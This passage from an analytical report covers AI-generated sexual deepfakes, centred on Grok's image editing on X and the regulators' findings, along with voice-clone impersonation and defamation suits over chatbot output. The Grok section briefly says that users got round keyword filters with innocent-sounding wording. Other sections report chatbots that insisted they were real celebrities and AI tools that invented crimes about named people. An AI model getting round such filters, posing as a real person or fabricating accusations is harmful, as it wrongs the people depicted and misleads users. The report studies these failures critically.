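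Small percentages like these are sensitive to mistakes. In a sample of 16,000, a rate of 2.2% means about 350 people. If one in 100 non-victims ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, they would account for about 160 of the 350. Surveys also miss some victims, because many people never discover that someone has made a fake of them. Redmiles points out that detecting that an image is fake is different from detecting that it shows you.

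Survey results also depend on who chooses to take part. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes a multi-country survey from mid-2023 in which people were told the topic at the start and could opt out or answer "prefer not to say". It was right to give them these options, but victims may have been more likely than others to leave, or more likely to stay because the subject mattered to them. The survey was also done more than two years before Grok gained image editing on X, so its rates are probably out of date.

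Sharers in the survey that PsyPost describes more often reported sharing fakes of men (56%) than of women (41%). By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that non-consensual intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls, and in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 80.9% of the people targeted appeared feminine. Some sharers may have answered the survey untruthfully. Others may have shared pictures privately, where a study of public posts would not find them, since perpetrators most often targeted current or former partners.

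### What the answers can contribute to a rule

Desroches and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over, and 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Yet about 25% either thought it was morally and legally acceptable to make, view, share or sell them without consent, or were neutral. These figures add up to about 117%, so at least 17% of respondents must have called sexual deepfakes harmful while being accepting or neutral about them. A developer who asks labellers "Is this harmful?" could therefore get different labels from one who asks "Is this acceptable?", with the same people labelling the same images.

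Most respondents also considered having a phone stolen more harmful than a sexual deepfake, and according to the technology news site DIGIT, they ranked scams as more harmful too. Desroches and colleagues' review found that the psychological effects of deepfake abuse can resemble many of those of sexual assault. A company that relied on public opinion alone to decide how much weight to give a missed case of abuse might give it too little.

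People who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to hold views aligned with misogyny, and to feel positively about AI. The link with positive feelings about AI could matter for filters, because developers sometimes recruit labellers with AI expertise, as Liu and colleagues did for their video tests. People with that expertise may not feel positively about AI, but a developer could check whether they are more accepting of sexual deepfakes by comparing their answers with those of a wider group.

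Surveys are most useful for choosing what a system should do when the person depicted has not said whether they object. Every study found strong opposition to sexual fakes, which supports refusing them by default. But an average cannot replace an individual's consent. Even if nine people in ten would not mind appearing in a fake football video, the tenth still has a reason to object.

Surveys can settle identifiability more directly, because it depends on whether an audience recognises someone. Redmiles describes a task from psychology in which people see a face and give a name or another identifying detail, such as a film role. Klonick notes that courts already use surveys to judge likeness in trademark disputes. For the picture of the classmate, the right sample would be students on the course, since a national panel would not recognise the classmate.

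Existing surveys leave out many of the people most at risk. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, content creators made up 25.1% of the targets and celebrities 23.9%, but a survey of the general public will include few of either. Varen notes in *Deepfakes and Sex Work* that discussions of deepfakes rarely consider the effects on sex workers. Eaton and colleagues surveyed only adults, 79.6% of them white, and Desroches and colleagues included nobody under 16, although schoolchildren are among the victims.

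Women in more conservative societies may also face consequences that Western respondents would not think of. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) examines how gender norms, family relationships and taboos shape the harm, and how women decide whether it is safe to seek help. The participants rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment and described them as inherently dangerous. A woman who cannot safely tell her family about a fake may also be unable to report it to the platform or the police, so a rule that applies only after she complains would not protect her.

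## Deployed systems: sexualised images, fake voices and borrowed identities

In the last days of 2025, people who had posted ordinary photographs on the social network X began to find sexualised versions of them in the replies. Other users had requested these images from Grok, the chatbot built into X, and anyone who read the thread could see them.

The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI develops Grok. They have shared a parent company since March 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has owned that parent since February 2026.

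### How Grok came to edit other people's photographs

People could use Grok on its own website and app, in a chat window inside X, or by addressing a public account, @Grok, in any thread. Pictures from the website and the chat window stayed private unless the user shared them, but @Grok posted its pictures publicly in the thread.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | @Grok starts to make pictures, and about a month later to edit them |
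| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves the original face better when it edits a photograph |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other users' pictures |
| 28 December 2025 | The companies begin to investigate, and @Grok posts an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks @Grok from making sexualised fakes of identifiable people, and only paying subscribers can now get pictures from @Grok |
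| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the block to its website and app and to the chat window in X |
| 16 and 22 January 2026 | X gives its safety staff stricter guidelines |

The July upgrade mattered because it let the model keep a person's face when editing a photograph, which made the result much more likely to be recognisable as that person. An edit that distorts the face may not look like anyone in particular.

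xAI already had filters before December. They checked both the requests and the finished pictures, partly with classifiers that looked for particular words, such as "child". xAI also compared pictures with lists of known child abuse images, but such a list cannot include a picture that Grok has only just made. The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" got round the filters with innocent-sounding words. None of the filters checked whether the person in the photograph had agreed to the edit, and the companies had no other process for finding out.

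*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, disputes that users had to get round any safeguards, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests. Both accounts could be true of different requests, since a filter that looks for certain words blocks requests containing them and lets the rest through. Many of the requests were for swimwear, which is a normal request for a picture of an invented woman or a clothing brand's own model. xAI's rules prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", which a bikini picture arguably does not do.

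X later extended its rules to pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that @Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It also reported on 22 January that the app and website still produced sexual content in private, eight days after xAI says it extended its block to them. Both could be true if the content showed invented people, whom the block did not cover. But AI Forensics found that Grok could still sexualise pictures of individuals on 20 January, so the block probably also missed some images of real people.

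### Counting the images

Neither company has published a full count, so the available figures come from outsiders who collected the pictures that @Grok posted publicly.

Conger and colleagues used an analytics company's data to show that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find women and the other to classify the images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images for *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and used an AI tool to classify them. In *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering by content, used a Google model to describe each one, and confirmed the proportions by examining 100 by hand.

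| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Pictures counted | Sexualised images of women | Realistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million | None |

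The two totals are closer than they seem. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's images, about 2.4 million of its 3 million showed women. The Center's count also covered two more days, and Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count of similar scale, in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with daily averages of 200,000 and 270,000 from the two larger studies.

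The estimate for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 on X. Each sampled image represents about 230 on X, so chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates what the Center measured, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the Center included images of children in swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition.

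None of these figures is a count of people who were wronged. The Center did not collect the requests or the original photographs, and it says it could not assess consent. Its estimate of 3 million therefore includes any pictures of invented women, users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves, and people whose original photograph was already sexualised. The Commissioner's report restates the estimate as 3 million sexualised "deepfakes", which assumes that all the images showed real people. But the Commissioner took no position on the exact volume, and the legal findings do not depend on it.

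Bouchaud offers some indirect evidence about consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to somebody else's post. But perhaps only a quarter of the 50,000 posts requested an image, and some asked Grok ordinary questions, so the figures don't measure how often people used Grok to undress the person they were replying to.

Google's model recognised a public figure in only 6% of Bouchaud's images. It may have missed minor celebrities, but most of the other people were probably ordinary users or influencers with small followings. A filter that protected only famous faces would have missed nearly all of the images. The public figures who appeared most often were Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers, so the sexualised pictures may have included an even smaller share of famous people.

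The companies' records could settle some of these questions, but the companies gave the Commissioner few numbers. X had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. This does not contradict the estimates in the millions, because it counts only posts that users in Canada reported and X agreed were abusive. X also said that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the starting number. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a count for the website and app.

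Despite these gaps, the studies leave little doubt that the scale was new. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, and @Grok probably posted more sexualised images every day than the forum had videos.

### Why the images multiplied

The cause of the surge is less clear. The Center emphasises the "Edit Image" button, which X introduced a few days before the rapid growth began. But @Grok posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, even though the button was available for most of that time. It posted about 14 times as many in the next nine days. The Commissioner's report also says the button sent users to Grok's website, whereas the estimates cover images that @Grok posted in threads.

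Conger and colleagues point instead to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The button may still have contributed by showing users that Grok could edit any photograph. Public replies could also have spread the idea, since everyone who saw an altered picture also saw how to ask for one. The rise in numbers is consistent with all of these explanations.

CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis by a group that investigates online abuse, notes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image model far less visibly at scale than Grok. It suggests that even basic safeguards, such as filtering unsafe requests, can be effective. This is plausible, but the comparison does not settle it, because those tools do not reply with pictures in public threads as Grok does. If someone makes a sexual image of a colleague in a private chat, researchers have no public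 post to count.

The fall in January has several possible explanations too. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. By then xAI had blocked some requests and limited @Grok's pictures to subscribers, X had suspended accounts, and several governments had announced investigations. The limit to subscribers would reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the sexualised share only if subscribers asked for different things from other users.

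Comparing @Grok with the website and app might have separated these causes. xAI blocked sexualised fakes by @Grok on 8 January but did not extend the block to the website and app until 14 January. If the block worked, the number of sexualised images should have fallen on @Grok during those six days and stayed level elsewhere. The comparison would have to be limited to subscribers, because the limit on non-subscribers began on the same day as the first block. It would also require counts for the website and app, which xAI says it cannot produce. A company could learn more by giving a new button or filter to randomly chosen accounts first, though testing an "undressing" tool on real people's photographs this way would be hard to defend.

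Unlike image counts, a company's internal documents can show which risks it had considered. In its privacy assessment, xAI acknowledged that people could use realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it treated the occasional sexualised fake as a low risk, and relied partly on limiting what people could do without logging in. That might deter a few criminals who wanted to hide their identity, but the Commissioner found that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make sexualised fakes. xAI also did no separate assessment of @Grok, because it saw the account as another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed because only @Grok showed every picture to the whole thread.

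### Who answers for a picture that a user requested

X and xAI told the Commissioner that users are primarily responsible because they choose the photograph, write the request and decide whether to share the result. On this view, the user collects and discloses someone's personal information, and the law does not require the companies to obtain consent because the user's purpose is personal or artistic. The companies also said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse.

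Holding the user responsible makes some sense, because the user is often the only one who knows whether the person in the photograph agreed. But the company is responsible too. The Commissioner found that the companies collect the photographs and requests, and turn them into pictures with a tool they built, host and run as a business.

Canadian law defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The Commissioner also held that an AI-generated picture of an identifiable person meets this definition even if nothing it shows is real. The person therefore has a claim even if a caption discloses that AI made the picture, although such a caption usually defeats a defamation claim.

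The companies admitted that they did not check consent. The Commissioner accepted that checking might be difficult or even impractical on a general social network or a free chatbot. But she held that this does not reduce a company's obligations, particularly when its own design choices created the difficulty. If a company cannot verify consent, it has to prevent sexualised fakes effectively. This amounts to the "refuse all" policy in the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests, a policy that is reasonable where the harm is severe.

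This reasoning could apply to many other images. A picture of a colleague in a party hat is also about an identifiable individual, but hardly anyone would expect a company to get the colleague's written permission. The Commissioner avoided this result by limiting the investigation to sexualised fakes. Under Canadian law, the kind of consent a company needs depends on how sensitive the information is, what the person would expect and how much harm could follow. Sexualised fakes require express consent on all three grounds. The report does not settle what companies must do about pictures that are merely embarrassing.

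The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to independent audits and quarterly reports with evidence of how well the safeguards work. They had also added safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing. The Commissioner has no power to issue orders under current law, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), so the complaint remained unresolved when the findings came out in June.

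The same disagreement has reached the American courts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November. The states allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company replied that people who used Grok to make the material at issue broke its terms and worked hard to get round its protections, which it then promptly tightened. In July, xAI had sued a user it accused of generating child abuse images. A court could find both that user and the company at fault.

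### The British and European cases

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulators' decisions. The investigation therefore concerns X's duties as a social network, which include protecting users in Britain from intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March from accounts it controlled.

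On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this flaw, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet published a provisional decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

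The European Commission opened its own case two weeks after Ofcom. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, and whether X should have sent it a risk report first (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the case as undecided. She found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. She argues that companies should not be able to leave a built-in service out of these reports, and asks whether Europe needed its new ban on "nudification" tools or better enforcement of the law it had.

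Her point about scope applies to both cases. AI Forensics argued in January that the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website. A regulator's powers may therefore depend on which service made a picture, even if the woman in it is the same.

Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that users had Grok make after she criticised Musk and Grok in public. ABC News reported the claim in June in *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She alleges misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Her evidence includes a video that she says showed her being drugged and prepared for a sexual assault. She wants damages, an acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully, and an order requiring "effective and permanent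 technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. The company, by then called SpaceXSI, denied liability in its defence, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

The order she seeks would be unusual because it would protect one named person. To comply, the company could block such images of everyone, or it could train its filter to recognise her face and name. The second option would protect her, but every other victim would have to bring a similar claim and let the company store a record of their face.

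### Cloned voices and borrowed names

Most of the people in Grok's pictures were not famous, but someone who borrows an identity to deceive an audience usually needs a person the audience already knows. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him in 2025 of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate. He argued in part that the message never gave Biden's name. This is a weak argument that Biden was not identifiable, since the voice was meant to make listeners think he was speaking. Kramer also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary, and the verdict does not show which argument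 the jury accepted.

In 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. One message invited its recipient to talk on the messaging app Signal, and nothing in the content of such an invitation would lead a content-only classifier to block it.

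Scammers use the same method on a larger scale. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of these advertisements use AI-generated or altered footage of public figures to suggest falsely that those people made money from an investment. The Commission counted millions of scam advertisements and billions of views, but these totals cover every kind of scam, not only those that use a real person's likeness. Meta can still contest the findings.

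A genuine endorsement could look identical to one of these advertisements. The Commission suggests, among other things, that Meta verify who its advertisers are, which would give Meta information it cannot get by examining the video.

Chatbots can keep up an impersonation for a whole conversation. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's services had hosted dozens of chatbots imitating celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. During weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities and made sexual advances. Meta's rules allowed labelled parodies, but a label at the top of the screen does little good if the chatbot contradicts it. A chatbot that flirted as an invented film star would not have impersonated anyone, though it could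 still mislead a vulnerable user who thought the star was real.

Putting a person's name on AI output can be wrong even when the output is useful. In Angwin v. Superhuman, the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly over a feature that presented AI-generated writing advice under the names of real authors. Advice to shorten an opening paragraph, for example, might be excellent, and would be unobjectionable if it were presented as the software's own. Presenting it under an author's name suggests that the author gave or at least approved the advice, and uses the author's reputation to sell a product.

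The company could add a notice that the authors were not involved. This would correct the user's belief, but the product would still benefit from their names. However, writers have always taught by invoking other writers, and a teacher who tells a class that Orwell would cut a certain word is not impersonating him, because the class knows the opinion is the teacher's. A rule against all advice that mentions an author would prohibit the teacher's remark as well as the false attribution.

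A deceiver can also invent identities instead of using real ones. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site The Record, describes an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalist identities. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Marchal and colleagues call this sockpuppeting. Because the journalists were invented, there was no real journalist who could recognise themselves and complain.

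Using a real person's name gives a deceiver immediate trust, but that person may notice and deny the message, as Biden's office did with the robocall. Deceivers who invent a journalist avoid this risk but have to build trust article by article. A safeguard that checks whether an output imitates a real person would therefore help people who are impersonated, but it would not stop campaigns that use invented people. To catch the invented Iranian journalists, an editor would have to check whether they existed.

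Impersonation is less completely documented than Grok's images. Researchers could sample @Grok's pictures because it posted them in public, but a cloned voice on the phone usually leaves no public trace. Known cases tend to involve the impersonation of people important enough for someone to check, such as a president or a secretary of state. These cases show that the method works well enough for people to try it, but they don't show how often it succeeds when an ordinary family gets a call in a familiar voice.

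### False pictures of real places

The harm can also depend on which place an output depicts. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in north-west England, a picture on social media appeared to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found it intact, and the picture was apparently an AI-generated hoax. The closure delayed 32 trains.

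A picture of an invented bridge with the same damage would not have caused any delays. If the earthquake had damaged the real bridge, the picture would have been a valuable warning, and a filter that blocked it could have put passengers in danger.

Cause and effect are clearer here than in the Grok case, where the effect has to be inferred from a rise in numbers. Network Rail could say that it stopped the trains because of the picture. It had to act before it knew whether the picture was real, because otherwise trains would have crossed a bridge that might have been broken. Within about two hours, an inspection showed that the picture was false. For most people who appear in a false picture, no one can check it as quickly and announce the result to everyone who saw it.

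## Court cases over false statements about named people and firms

A court can also establish that a statement about someone is false, but this usually takes years, compared with the two hours Network Rail needed. Since 2023, people and firms have sued the developers of chatbots and AI search tools over invented crimes, lawsuits and frauds. No American court appears to have held a developer liable yet, and most of the cases are still at an early stage.

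### How true statements about one man became false about another

Battle v. Microsoft concerns text that Microsoft's Bing search engine generated in 2023 for the name "Jeffery Battle". The text merged an aerospace lecturer with a convicted terrorist in several steps, one of which was the word "However". Browning reproduces the text in full.

1. The text opens with the lecturer's name and his nickname, "The Aerospace Professor". It lists his company, his Air Force service and his degrees, all correctly.
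2. It then gives the prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban, but refers to him only as "Battle". The middle name and the different spelling, which might have alerted readers to a second man, have disappeared.
3. "However" presents the prison sentence as a contrast with the degrees, which makes sense only if one man has both.
4. The next sentence, about two more years in prison for refusing to testify, starts with "He". Readers take a pronoun to refer to the person just mentioned, so they attribute these years to the lecturer too.
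5. A link leads to the Wikipedia page about the convict, where a reader who wants to check the prison sentence will find it confirmed.

Each sentence is true of one of the two men, so a program that checked the sentences one at a time against web pages would find support for all of them unless it also checked whether the pages were about the same man. Spelling is a weak clue, because even published copies of the Bing text spell the lecturer's name differently. He is "Jeffery" in Browning's article but "Jeffrey", like the convict, in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's overview of these cases, *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026).

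Battle reported the error to Microsoft. At times the false result disappeared from Bing, then returned elsewhere in the search results. In July 2023 he sued for $25 million without a lawyer. In October 2024 a federal judge enforced the terms of his Microsoft account, which required private arbitration, so he never got a public ruling on whether the text defamed him. Someone who had never accepted those terms would presumably have stayed in court.

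### More cases of mistaken identity

James Keene's case against Google probably began with a similar error. Keene, an author and television producer, once went to prison for a drug offence and earned his release by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, on behalf of the FBI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia, which he says contained no such claim. Hall is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, and a summary from June 2026 placed Keene there too.

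According to Bot Mutiny, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of Keene's case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October that added newer statements, some of which are harder to call false. For example, he denies having been a "drug-dealing kingpin", but how much someone has to sell to be a kingpin is partly a matter of opinion.

The Minnesota solar firm Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 under its legal name, LTL LED. Google's AI Overviews had included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the firm over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not this one. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers told the firm they had cancelled their contracts after finding the supposed lawsuit through Google.

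Four of the firm's officers are also suing because some of the summaries named them. The summaries linked to numerous sources, but according to the complaint described in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of them reported such a lawsuit. The only significant ruling so far is procedural. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court after finding that Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

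On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for either company. Users who did so got an AI summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. The summary had confused the publishers with other firms suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*.

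Google argued that the summary's content was not its own. The court disagreed because the summary did more than list links, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Australian university UTS (2026) stresses that the ruling is preliminary, and Google planned to appeal.

### An invented accusation with a real name

Mark Walters hosts a syndicated American radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling from it while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters and then for the whole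 complaint, and ChatGPT made up both, with a false case number.

Nobody had committed this embezzlement, so ChatGPT had not confused Walters with someone else. His name may have come up because it often appears near the foundation's in writing about guns, much as ChatGPT apparently linked Lemley to trade secrets. A summary that named a nonexistent treasurer would have been just as inaccurate but would not have defamed Walters.

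Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost without a trial on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone, a law firm, explains that Judge Tracie Cason gave three independent reasons:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document, he had the real complaint to compare, and within about 90 minutes he had established that the answer was false.
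- **No fault.** Walters did not show that OpenAI had been careless. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and the judge found none.
- **No damages.** Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and Riehl, its only reader, had doubted it from the start.

Two of these findings could have been different if someone else had read the answer. For example, the neighbour's employer might ask ChatGPT about her, believe a false claim that she stole something, and dismiss her. The employer would have no document to check the answer against, and the neighbour would have lost her job. Fault would still be as hard for her to prove as it was for Walters.

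Sometimes the only person who reads a chatbot's invented accusation is the person it is about. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. It also gave his home town and the correct number and sex of his children, so people who knew him could have recognised him. A defamation claim would have been difficult without another reader, but European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate whether or not anyone else has read it.

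The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had attributed fabricated content to it, including an interview with a politician that never took place. A respected agency's name makes an invented interview more believable, and the agency's reputation suffers when readers discover that the interview is false.

In January 2026, a woman whose photographs Grok had sexualised filed a proposed class action in California. According to Quinn Emanuel, she argues that the pictures falsely suggest that someone photographed her that way. Such claims are harder to make when people saw the pictures in a public thread, because they could often also see the request to Grok and so knew the pictures were fake.

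### The 22 statements about Robby Starbuck

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026) concerns 22 answers that Google's AI tools allegedly gave about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The answers included accusations of rape and stalking, a claim that he had been convicted of assault, and a story in which he shot a man in the leg. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

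On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claimant could possibly win, so Adams did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. He is seeking damages for 22 statements, all made after Google merged Bard, its earlier chatbot, into its newer Gemini system in 2024. Claims Journal describes the case as being about Bard, which allegedly linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, but he is not seeking damages for Bard's answers, and Adams treated them only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

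This low standard mattered most for the question of who had read the statements. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false information about him, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on its count. Adams accepted the figure because it was at least possible that the AI kept track of its users and reported the number correctly. The figure is very weak evidence, since a chatbot can easily make up a precise number. Google's records would be a much better source, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

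### Who sues, and how the cases end

These cases don't show how often AI systems defame people. PPC Land counted at least six American lawsuits over about two years, which is very few for products with so many users. The claimants include a radio host, an activist and an author with a television series, who all have an audience and a public reputation to defend. A private person might not sue, because they may never learn what a chatbot told an employer about them.

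Even some public figures decide not to sue. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, discovered that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the bribery. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but gave up after a newer version described his role correctly. He also cited the legal costs and the difficulty of proving how many people had read the false answer.

Several cases left the courts before a judge ruled on the main questions. Battle's case went to arbitration. Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta, over false claims that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, ended in a settlement in August 2025. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. A settlement like this may reflect a company's wish to avoid publicity as much as the strength of the claim.

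The amounts claimants ask for are also poor evidence of harm. Wolf River claims between $110 million and $210 million, but the documented cancelled contracts are worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Quinn Emanuel. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint and "$250.000.000" [sic] later in it.

### Whether a warning defeats the claim

OpenAI told Riehl in its terms to check ChatGPT's answers, and warned on the screen that ChatGPT might give inaccurate information about people. In Keene's case, Google argued in January 2026 that similar warnings meant ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026).

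Browning argues that newspapers are not protected from libel claims just because everyone knows they make mistakes. Henderson and colleagues also expect most disclaimers to fail. Many users ignore them as boilerplate, and lawyers have submitted fictitious cases from ChatGPT to a court. OpenAI's own advertising promised "Instant Answers". Henderson and colleagues add that as models improve and mistakes become rare, the same warnings will remain, so errors will surprise people more.

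Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones. ChatGPT's message that it could not open Riehl's document gave him a reason to distrust its summary of that document. A notice that AI "may include mistakes" applies equally to a florist's opening hours and an accusation of murder, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than the other. The caption in Byrd v. Hustler defeated the claim because it disclosed that the specific photograph on the page was altered. Wolf River's customers are the best evidence against relying on general notices, since any such notice they saw did not stop them from cancelling.

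Two American judges considered Google's warnings in 2026, but neither settled the matter. Judge Adams had no record of which warnings had appeared to whom, and Judge Durkin found that the parties disputed whether Keene's readers had seen any warning.

An effective warning may also shift some responsibility to the user. If the neighbour's employer knows that a chatbot's answer may be invented and tells the whole staff about the theft anyway, the employer is more clearly at fault than someone who had no reason to doubt the answer.

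### Whether a private answer is publication

One reader other than the claimant is enough for defamation, so the dispute is over who publishes a chatbot's private answer. OpenAI argued early in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output was not publication. The court let the case continue without explaining why, so the argument remains unresolved.

A developer can point out that the user chose the question and the software responded automatically. Courts have accepted a similar argument in copyright cases. Henderson and colleagues expect the argument to fail in cases over false statements because the company designed its system to answer questions, even though nobody there chose the particular answer.

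They do think the wording of the request matters. Suppose a chatbot describes a robbery by a man called Brian Lee. The account is a factual claim if the user asked what crimes Lee had committed, but fiction if the user asked for a story about a robber with that name. In the second case, only a user who passes the story on as fact defames him. A request for "factual support" for the claim that Lee committed a robbery is less clear, since the user may want a story or may believe the accusation.

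In the United States, developers may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for information that someone else provided. Whether it covers AI-generated text is unsettled. Browning argues that it does not, because a company that helps create a false statement does more than pass on someone else's information. Battle's case supports this view, since Bing combined other people's accurate accounts of the two men into a false one.

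Henderson and colleagues think a system that only quotes other people's pages is more likely to qualify for protection. This could create a bad incentive, because a company might be protected if its system copied a page encouraging suicide word for word, but risk liability if it trained the system to rewrite such material and the result still caused harm.

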